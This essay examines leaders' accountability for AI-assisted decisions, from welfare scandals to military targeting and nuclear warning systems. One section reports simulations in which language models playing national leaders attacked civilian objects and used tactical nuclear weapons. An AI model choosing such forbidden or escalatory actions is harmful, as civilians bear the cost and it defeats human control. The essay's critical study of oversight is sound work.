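In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded they repay a whole year's benefits over a small paperwork error. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications by risk. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand but were not told the reasons for the scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that having a foreign nationality raised a parent's score. The model affected whom officials investigated, but the ruinous repayments came from a harsh interpretation of the law that the courts upheld for years.

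Some people inside the authority knew that it was treating parents unlawfully. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of its lawyers, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in a group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the parents had suffered an "unprecedented injustice", and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government.

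Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, resigned in 2019. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's entire cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election. Rutte stayed on as caretaker, his party gained a seat, and he formed another cabinet a year later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, but many waited years for a final settlement. Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensation in 2024.

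The cabinet's resignation had some value, because it officially acknowledged to the parents that the state had wronged them. But the whole cabinet resigned, so a minister who had ignored warnings was treated the same as one who had worked on something unrelated. Elections are similarly broad, because voters judge a leader's whole record with a single vote. Those who kept Rutte in office knew about the affair, and presumably cared about other things too.

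Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used simple averaging to estimate welfare recipients' fortnightly income. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only annual figures. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and was unemployed in the second, the scheme treated her as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which she received benefits and earned nothing. The government then demanded money from her unless she could prove that the figure was wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people.

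Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, received a briefing that said the scheme would need new legislation, and later a cabinet proposal that said it would not. In 2023 a Royal Commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found that he had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he failed to ask why the advice had changed. Morrison, who had since served as prime minister, rejected the finding. If Holmes was right, Morrison met the "should have known" form of the knowledge condition even if he did not understand the software.

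Stuart Robert, who became responsible for Australia's Robodebt scheme in 2019, told the royal commission that he had privately doubted the scheme but defended it in public, as a dutiful cabinet minister. His position is close to Weber's ethic for an official. Robert had some excuse, because Australian ministers must support cabinet decisions in public or resign, but he could have resigned.

No minister resigned over Robodebt. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve officials, including two former heads of departments, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The national anti-corruption body at first refused to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but reversed its decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. The inquiry explained to Australians what had happened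 far better than a resignation could have. But it came after most of the harm, and the ministers it criticised had already left the posts in which they ran the scheme.

In both countries, people had warned in writing that the government was breaking the law. A leader who uses AI advice will often have colleagues like Palmen, and does not need to be able to read code to hear from them.

### What voters authorised

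Voters can question a candidate, examine his record and decide whether to trust his judgment. If they elect him and he then follows recommendations he can't explain, he isn't making decisions in the way they authorised. They can still remove him, but that may not change how the government makes decisions.

Leaders have always relied on unelected advisers, and voters can judge how well a leader chooses them. But a parliamentary committee can question a chief economist about her advice, whereas the supplier of an AI model may not know why it gave a particular answer. Rival politicians may also consult the same model, in which case a new government would get much the same advice as the one voters replaced.

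In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He wanted to know what others had done and whether his government should do the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, an AI researcher at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman said the prime minister did not share sensitive information with the chatbots.

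Asking a chatbot for a second opinion is among the least worrying uses, and resembles the princes' counter-memoranda. But outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot supplied the second opinion or the first. Records of leaders' queries would help them find out. In 2025 the magazine *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT queries of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear on. If leaders had to keep such records, an inquiry could examine them as the Delaware court examined Kim's.

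Albania went further in September 2025, at least in name. Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's website, would become the minister for public procurement and rid public tenders of corruption. But Albania's constitution allows only people who could stand for parliament to be ministers. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so he must answer to parliament for its decisions. A company that lost a contract unfairly would presumably have to challenge the public body that awarded it, because Diella isn't a legal person. The people who choose Diella's data and criteria could also still be corrupt. In December 2025 prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders.

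Presidents are often harder to remove than prime ministers. The US Congress can remove a president only by impeachment, which is meant for serious misconduct, not poor judgment, and a president in his second term can't run again. Voters can still punish his party, but only for what they know about. If senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the Minab findings until after the midterm elections, as Bloomberg reported, they were trying to deny voters the information they needed to hold the president's party responsible.

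### Dirty hands

The leaders discussed so far made mistakes, but a leader may also do wrong deliberately for the public's benefit. In *Political Action* (1973), the American philosopher Michael Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war and who believes that torture is always wrong. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within a day, and the army has captured a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician orders his men to torture the prisoner. Walzer thinks this may have been the right decision, but that the politician is still guilty of a crime. In Walzer's view, the politician can show that he is a good man only by being willing to admit his guilt.

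Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences, reply that if torture really was the best choice, the politician did nothing wrong. They can add that feeling guilty is useful because it stops leaders from breaking moral rules too easily. Walzer answers that anyone who believed his guilt was merely useful would soon stop feeling it. This is a good objection to the utilitarian explanation of guilt, but it doesn't prove that the politician is guilty. That depends on whether a moral rule still binds someone who has an overriding reason to break it. Walzer thinks it does, since people who break such a rule usually offer excuses as well as justifications.

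Walzer's example of a firing squad also applies to AI advice. Officers sometimes load a few rifles with blanks, so that none of the soldiers knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Walzer sees no harm in this if the execution is right, because it spares innocent men needless guilt. But a soldier who believes the prisoner is innocent and takes comfort in the trick can't have taken that belief seriously. A leader deciding whether to torture a prisoner might take the same kind of comfort from an AI system's estimate of an 85 percent chance that the prisoner knows about the bombs. The estimate helps the leader judge whether torture is likely to save anyone, but the leader would still be ordering torture.

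Walzer also asks what a leader with dirty hands should suffer. He distrusts Weber's answer, inner torment, because the leader himself decides how much he suffers. He prefers the answer in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, in which terrorists who have killed for justice accept their own execution, but he admits that there is rarely anyone to penalize politicians. In 2016 the Chilcot inquiry found that the British government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty before the 2003 invasion. Tony Blair, the former prime minister, faced no formal penalty. He expressed sorrow and regret but said he would make the same decision again with the same information.

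The strike on the school in Minab was not a case of dirty hands, since nobody is known to have thought that destroying a school was necessary. The order for an overwhelming first attack might have been such a case, if the leaders who gave it knew it would kill more civilians and believed it would shorten the war. They would then be responsible for that choice.

### Decisions to go to war

Most writing on military AI concerns how armies fight, but *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) is about how AI might affect whether a state goes to war. Automated defences could start a conflict by themselves, or AI could advise leaders who still make the decision. Companies have reportedly tested systems that predict an enemy's attacks. Erskine and Miller expect governments to use such predictions directly in decisions about war, though they accept that this is still speculative.

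*AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine, 2025), the policy report of a project funded by Australia's defence department, describes two dangers of AI advice on whether to use force. One is "misplaced responsibility", in which leaders come to feel that a machine has taken over their responsibility for the decision. The other is "predicted permissibility", in which a forecast makes a difficult judgment about whether a war is justified seem more certain than it is.

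A calculation shows how a forecast can mislead. Suppose that the adversary is really about to attack in one crisis out of a hundred. A system detects nine in ten of these attacks, and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other crises. When it gives a warning, the chance that an attack is coming is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 percent. A president who remembers only that the system catches nine attacks in ten might strike first, and would usually be starting a war with a country that had not been about to attack.

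Nobody can measure these rates well, because wars are rare and each crisis differs from the last. Neil Renic argues that this uncertainty is permanent, and that leaders need a "tragic sensibility", an awareness of how little they can foresee. He therefore thinks hopes of using AI to judge how likely a war is to succeed or escalate are largely misplaced.

Other contributors to the project are more hopeful. Karina Vold thinks AI could help tired and emotional people to reason about strategy. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes consider the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1983 Able Archer exercise, which alarmed Soviet leaders. They suggest that AI could help a leader recognise that an adversary is acting out of fear, and see how the leader's own actions may have caused that fear. Such help would be very valuable, but thought experiments about past crises are weak evidence that AI could provide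 it.

Erskine and Miller support their worry about misplaced responsibility by claiming that language models only predict the next symbol and cannot reason or exercise judgment. Many researchers would dispute that claim, but the worry doesn't depend on it, because leaders may find it even easier to defer to a machine that reasons well. Filler thinks any resulting gap in accountability comes from institutions' choices, not from the technology.

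Mitja Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", in which humans take responsibility for what a machine contributes. She recommends a body of technical, legal and ethical experts to advise the people who decide on war. Such a body could give a president the independent advice he needs, but he could also blame it unless he had to explain publicly why he followed or rejected its advice.

Inquiries into past wars have relied on minutes and memos, and Sarah Logan expects such records to be less informative where AI has replaced part of the discussion. She suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law so that investigators can assign accountability without a complete record. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, thinks a state that attacks because of an AI error has probably broken international law unless its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. She also warns that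 an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's.

### Language models in simulated crises

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how language models make such decisions themselves by running 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models attacked civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the average score for simulated civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

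In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller kind meant for the battlefield, and no model ever chose to surrender.

Neither study had a human comparison group, so these numbers don't show whether human players would have done better under the same rules. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and the models agreed on much of the broad strategy, but the models could be more aggressive. Models may also treat a simulation as a game or a story. None of these experiments measured whether a president would follow a model's advice.

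Drinkall's comparison is still useful to a government choosing a model. He argues that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. If a defence minister buys the more aggressive of two models after seeing results like these, she can't later say that its aggression was unforeseeable.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments' strongest promises of human control concern nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear use. In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 61 states supported a non-binding document that called for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Two months later Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions about nuclear use. Russia did not join any of these statements.

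The promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, which hardly any government seems to want. They cover advice much less. The word "informing" in the Seoul document might require people to check the intelligence a president receives, and American planning guidance uses the same word. But an official who reads an AI summary and passes it on could arguably satisfy the requirement without knowing whether the summary is true.

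Erskine and Miller point out that the United States has eighteen intelligence organisations, each of which may use AI in its own way. A president could therefore receive several conflicting recommendations. The disagreement would be useful if he had a week to examine it, but during a suspected missile attack he might have only a few minutes. The president alone has the authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so no colleague could stop him if he simply endorsed an AI system's recommendation.

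In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov's doubt came from knowledge that the warning system had not given him. A president who received satellite data, radar analysis and intelligence summaries through a single AI system might have no independent reason to hesitate.

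Benjamin Zala, another member of Erskine's project, therefore recommends limiting what governments do with AI-assisted warnings. Governments could, for instance, use the warnings to work out how to evade an incoming attack. A false alarm would be much less dangerous there than in a decision to retaliate.

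## When it is fair to hold the leader answerable

A president who receives a missile warning can't check the satellite himself, with or without AI. He depends on officers like Petrov, and he has to answer for his decision even if they mislead him. Generals, chief executives and ministers also sign papers they couldn't have written and can't fully check. If it is fair to hold them answerable for trusting a staff officer who made a mistake, it may seem just as fair when the mistake came from an AI system.

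### The staff officer and the AI system

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

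Ramos could not look through his snipers' scopes, and everything he heard supported the same conclusion. If his account is right, he hardly seems to deserve punishment. But it would have been strange for him to tell his commander to take the matter up with the snipers, because he gave the order and could explain why he had trusted them.

A general who relies on an AI system resembles Ramos in some respects but not in others.

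| | Staff officer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The army posts him, but the general can ask for someone else | A procurement office buys it, often for many headquarters at once |
| Track record | The general has watched him work for months | Testers may have thousands of results, but an update can change how it behaves |
| Questioning | He can say what he looked at and what he left out | It may reply, but the reply may not match how it produced the list |
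| Stake in being right | A bad mistake can end his career | Nothing much like a career |
| Own liability | A court martial can try him for neglecting his duty | None, though the supplier may owe something under its contract |
| Errors | Mostly his own | Every copy may make the same one |

The analogy between AI advisers and a general's staff is stronger than it looks when it comes to selection and questioning. Generals seldom choose all their own staff, and people are poor at explaining their own judgments. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the one on the far right. None of them mentioned its position as a reason. An officer's stake in being right can also harm his advice as well as improve it, because he may keep quiet about his doubts to please the general.

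The analogy is much weaker on track records, because a general's own experience may be the best evidence anyone has about her staff officer, but the army can know far more than she does about the software. Suppose she verifies fifty of a system's recommendations and finds no errors. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, this rules out only error rates above about 6 percent (roughly 3 divided by the number of cases). If a hundred generals did the same and pooled their results, the army could rule out rates above about 0.06 percent, at least for similar cases.

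Shared errors make this difference more important. Suppose a hundred headquarters each have to deal with one outdated record. If each relies on a staff officer with an independent 5 percent chance of missing the problem, about five will strike the wrong building. If they all use the same software, and there is a 5 percent chance that it can't recognise such records, there is a 95 percent chance that none will strike the wrong building and a 5 percent chance that all hundred will. The average number of wrong strikes is the same, but no general could see the danger from her own headquarters, where the software would have worked perfectly until then. Somebody therefore has a duty to compare results across headquarters and warn her, which nobody had for a single staff officer.

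A general isn't more culpable just because there is no one else to blame. If a careless staff officer misleads her, he deserves blame for his carelessness, and she deserves blame for any carelessness of her own. Replacing him with software removes his share of the blame but doesn't make her more careless. But it may give her a new duty. If the officer used to telephone someone who knew the region, for example, she should ask who makes that call now.

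### Answering for someone else's mistake

Employers bear the most familiar kind of vicarious responsibility. In English and American law, an employer normally has to pay when an employee wrongly injures someone in the course of his work, however carefully the employer chose him. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist, his company pays. The usual justifications are that the company profits from the deliveries, can insure against accidents, and influences their number through its choice of drivers and schedules. These justifications apply equally if software plans the schedules.

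However, they apply to the company, not to the driver's manager, who normally owes the cyclist nothing unless he was at fault himself. The law of vicarious liability therefore supports making the army or the company pay for mistakes that began with an AI system, but gives little support for making their leaders pay.

It seems fair for a leader to have a vicarious duty to explain what happened, apologise for it and organise the repairs, even if she did nothing wrong. She accepted the office, she has the power to find out what happened, and an innocent person loses much less by explaining than by going to prison. It is harder to say whether removing her from office is a punishment. It need not be, since nobody has a right to command an army or run a ministry, but people may well take it as proof of guilt. An organisation that removes an innocent leader should therefore say publicly that she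 was innocent.

### Accepting blame in advance

Some philosophers think a leader could close the responsibility gap by agreeing beforehand to take the blame. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high standing could sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This person would need no other causal connection to the harm, and would enjoy the prestige of the office in return. Bereaved families would at least know whom to approach.

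The agreement doesn't seem to make the leader deserve blame. Suppose a general agrees on Monday to accept punishment for whatever a weapon does, and has a stroke on Tuesday. On Friday, while he is unconscious, the weapon kills a family because of a fault that nobody could have found. He is no guiltier than he was on Monday. Likewise, if a father offered to serve his son's prison sentence for theft, a court would refuse because the offer doesn't make him the thief. The father could, however, repay what his son stole.

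Maximilian Kiener makes a similar distinction in *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). He thinks a commander can make herself answerable by declaring that she is, much as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it. She can do so before or after the harm. He rejects the view that she can also make herself liable to blame and punishment this way.

David Enoch's *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2012) helps explain why a leader may have a duty to take responsibility for harm that wasn't his fault. Enoch thinks that Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child through no fault of his own, isn't responsible for the death but may be morally required to take responsibility for it. The death lies in the penumbra of the driver's agency, close to what he did without being fully his own doing. A bystander has no such duty. A general who checked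 the clinic's entry properly and was still mistaken is at least as close to the deaths as the driver, because he chose the building. If Enoch is right, it would be wrong for the general to refuse to face the families, even if he approved the strike blamelessly.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) call their version of accepting responsibility in advance a "moral gambit". People who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody predicted, and if they go ahead they accept moral responsibility for that too. They must know as much about the system as possible and have a justification based on its risks and benefits, and institutions must audit the system and provide remedies for mistakes. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal uses, so their argument does not support a general who accepts responsibility in advance for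 a list of bombing targets.

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, doubts that armed forces would enforce such an arrangement. He imagines an official called Jay, who takes the gambit and loses. If nobody imposes consequences on Jay, his acceptance achieves little beyond its effect on his conscience and reputation. Chomanski expects this to be the usual result in the United States, and cites the Kabul drone strike, after which the Pentagon punished no one. He also quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report on the power of American commanders to stop prosecutions of their own soldiers. Congress has since given independent military prosecutors authority over some serious crimes, including murder and manslaughter, but not over dereliction of duty, the charge that seems to fit Minab best.

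Chomanski also worries about the opposite outcome, in which enforcement works and makes people too cautious. Henry Miller, who led the American review of genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, was ready to recommend approval after four months. The average review at the time took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the signature from someone more senior while his supervisor was on holiday. Chomanski fears that an officer who has taken the gambit would behave like the supervisor, since people would blame her for deaths the system caused but seldom for deaths it could have prevented.

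This objection is strong against blaming people only when they act. Suppose a system has a 95 percent chance of saving ten people and a 5 percent chance of killing twenty. Using it saves a net 8.5 lives on average, but an officer who would be blamed only for the twenty deaths has good reason to leave it off. If she must also explain a decision not to use it, she has to say why she was willing to lose the ten. A duty to answer can cover both decisions more easily than punishment can, because investigators can ask her about a missed opportunity without accusing her.

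Accepting responsibility for a decision obliges a leader to answer for it and repair any harm. It doesn't make the leader culpable, but it can be evidence of culpability. A chief executive who signs a statement that he knows a system makes mistakes about sick leave can't later say that nobody told him. If he uses the system without checking for those mistakes, he deserves blame for taking that risk, just as he would if he had known about them and signed nothing.

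### What the leader must be given

A leader can't explain a decision she had no chance to understand. In a letter to Congress published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, three signatories ask that a human approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This is a good start, but culpability and answerability require more than time and information.

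If it takes half an hour to verify a building, the general needs twenty hours to verify all forty. In a four-hour evening he could verify eight. If one entry is false and he picks eight at random, he has a one in five chance of finding it. He would probably do better to start with the oldest records, but only if the list shows when someone last confirmed each one.

A date like that may be more useful than a long account of how the software works. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research suggesting that detailed explanations can overload people and make them more likely to accept the system's output. A leader also has to know which checks the system performs and which it leaves to her. The Centcom staff who expected Maven to flag old intelligence lacked this knowledge, even if they were excellent analysts.

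The leader must be able to refuse an individual recommendation, and refusing must not burden her more than agreeing. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* cites Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on "cognitive action bias", the tendency to act even when doing nothing would turn out better. If approval takes one click while refusal takes a written justification and a call to a superior, the organisation is making this bias worse. The organisation can reasonably ask for reasons, but it should ask for them whether she approves or refuses.

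An inquiry will need to know which version of the software the leader used, what was on her screen, and what she asked before signing. Someone other than the leader should keep these records, since a leader with something to hide may delete them, as Kim deleted his chat logs.

Finally, the leader needs some influence over which system she uses. A general may have had no say when the army bought his software, but he should at least be able to report a fault and have someone suspend the system until it is fixed. The people who bought it must answer for choosing it. Chief executives and ministers often choose the system themselves, so they have less excuse.

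A leader who lacks these things isn't automatically excused. If the general knows he can verify only eight targets, he can tell his superior that the other thirty-two are unverified. If she orders the strikes anyway, she takes on much of the responsibility for any mistake among them, but that responsibility stays with him if he signs without telling her.

### Meaningful human control

Governments often sum up such conditions in a phrase. According to The Cove, forty-two states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and British policy uses both "appropriate human oversight" and "meaningful human control". An army could adopt any of these phrases without giving the general more time to decide.

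Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), building on Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control. They set two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do, and to appreciate that others may justifiably hold that person responsible for its effects.

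A simple way to test tracking is to change a morally important fact and see whether the result changes. At Minab, the database, the software and the people who used them together failed this test, because the new fence did not change the site's classification. Tracing is harder to judge from the public evidence. Someone at Palantir presumably understood that Maven did not check for old records, but that person may not have known that Centcom staff were relying on it to do so.

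On this account, a person can approve every strike without having meaningful control. People can also have control without approving each action, as the engineers of an automatic airport train may if they understand the train well and it reliably stops when someone is caught in a door. This improves on rules that only count signatures. But the tracing condition requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. If that person is an engineer, the condition is met even if the general who signs understands nothing about the system, so meeting it isn't enough to justify blaming the general. The tracking condition also doesn't settle which reasons are relevant, so a system could arguably meet it by faithfully following a commander's wish to hit as many targets as possible.

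Requiring human oversight can even do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined forty-one policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. They often follow bad advice, and they often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Green also argued that the policies make faulty systems look legitimate, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the human in charge.

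In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. These conditions made the score easier to defend in court but did not make it more accurate.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. His evidence comes from civilian government. Public review would be difficult for a secret targeting system, though a legislature's defence committee could do some of it in private. Human review can still be useful on his argument, since a reviewer with separate knowledge, like Petrov, can catch a mistake that nobody else would. But the argument does show that an army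 should test its reviewers as well as its software, for instance by adding known false entries to practice lists and counting how many the reviewers find.

### What current rules require

The main American policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. It sets requirements for these weapons but bans no particular one, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the Pentagon last revised it. The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a hearing transcript from Capitol Releases, Senator Mark Kelly points out that this doesn't necessarily mean a human is involved when a weapon selects or attacks a target.

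Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 adds duties for the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include those that influence dismissals or assess people's eligibility for public benefits.

| What the decider needs | Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
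| Information | Controls and displays that trained operators can readily understand | Enough to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to automation bias |
| Competence | Training for operators | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and support |
| Power to refuse | Clear procedures for switching functions off | The ability to disregard, override or reverse an output, but no specific protection for someone who does |
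| Records | Auditable methods and data sources | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months |
| Influence over the choice of system | Senior officials review many autonomous weapons, but users have no guaranteed say | No guaranteed say for the overseer |

The European rules are closer to what a decision-maker needs, but they would not help the general, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. They would cover the software that scored employees on sick leave. They might not cover the minister's analysis, which helped her write a general rule and did not decide whether any particular household was eligible. The rules also do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028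 for AI built into regulated products.

The American directive may not cover the general either, because it is about weapons and his software only prepares a list. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026 and, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, wanted it by early September. The 2023 text still seems to be the latest public version. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Either change would make it less fair to blame a commander.

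The Pentagon is changing its targeting doctrine too. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, relaying Bloomberg, describes an unpublished revision from April 2026. The revision anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't include any. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. On Green's argument, that reply shouldn't reassure anyone until the Pentagon shows what the human can find out and refuse. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* also describes a Pentagon policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. If suppliers can't rule out uses for which a model is unsuitable, the officials who choose those uses bear more responsibility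 for them.

International rules are further away. A review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that before the conference, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop the agreement and recommend its legal form. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

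A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call at the UN General Assembly to negotiate an agreement, according to the Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying Reuters, lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of the plan for binding rules. Even a strong treaty might not help the general, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and he approves every target himself.

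The US Congress has paid more attention to AI advice. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for a hearing on 16 September, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists decision-support systems among its concerns. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to ensure control of AI-enabled decisions. The Pentagon tends to present speed as an achievement. In written testimony to a House committee in May, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), listed shorter targeting times in Centcom's region among the benefits of AI.

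A review from the same month suggests that the Pentagon has been taking away some of what commanders need. The DoD Inspector General (2026) examined a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, which contained 133 actions under eleven objectives. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. That month two senior officials proposed major changes to the plan. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped funding a database on civilian harm, cancelled steering meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the specialists. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy rejected a recommendation to plan how to comply with the law.

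Critics thought the review too mild. A former official who had led the Pentagon's assessments of civilian harm called it a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026), and a commentary on the website Just Security mentioned doubts about the inspector general's political independence. But even a mild review raises a difficulty for holding a leader answerable, because if Hegseth never formally decided to abandon the plan, there may be no signed order for him to defend. He can still be asked why he left the proposals undecided for more than a year while the specialists were leaving.

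The loss of the database also makes it harder for commanders to answer for strikes afterwards. The Intercept reports that on the day the review came out, the top American commander in the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database could have helped him do that.
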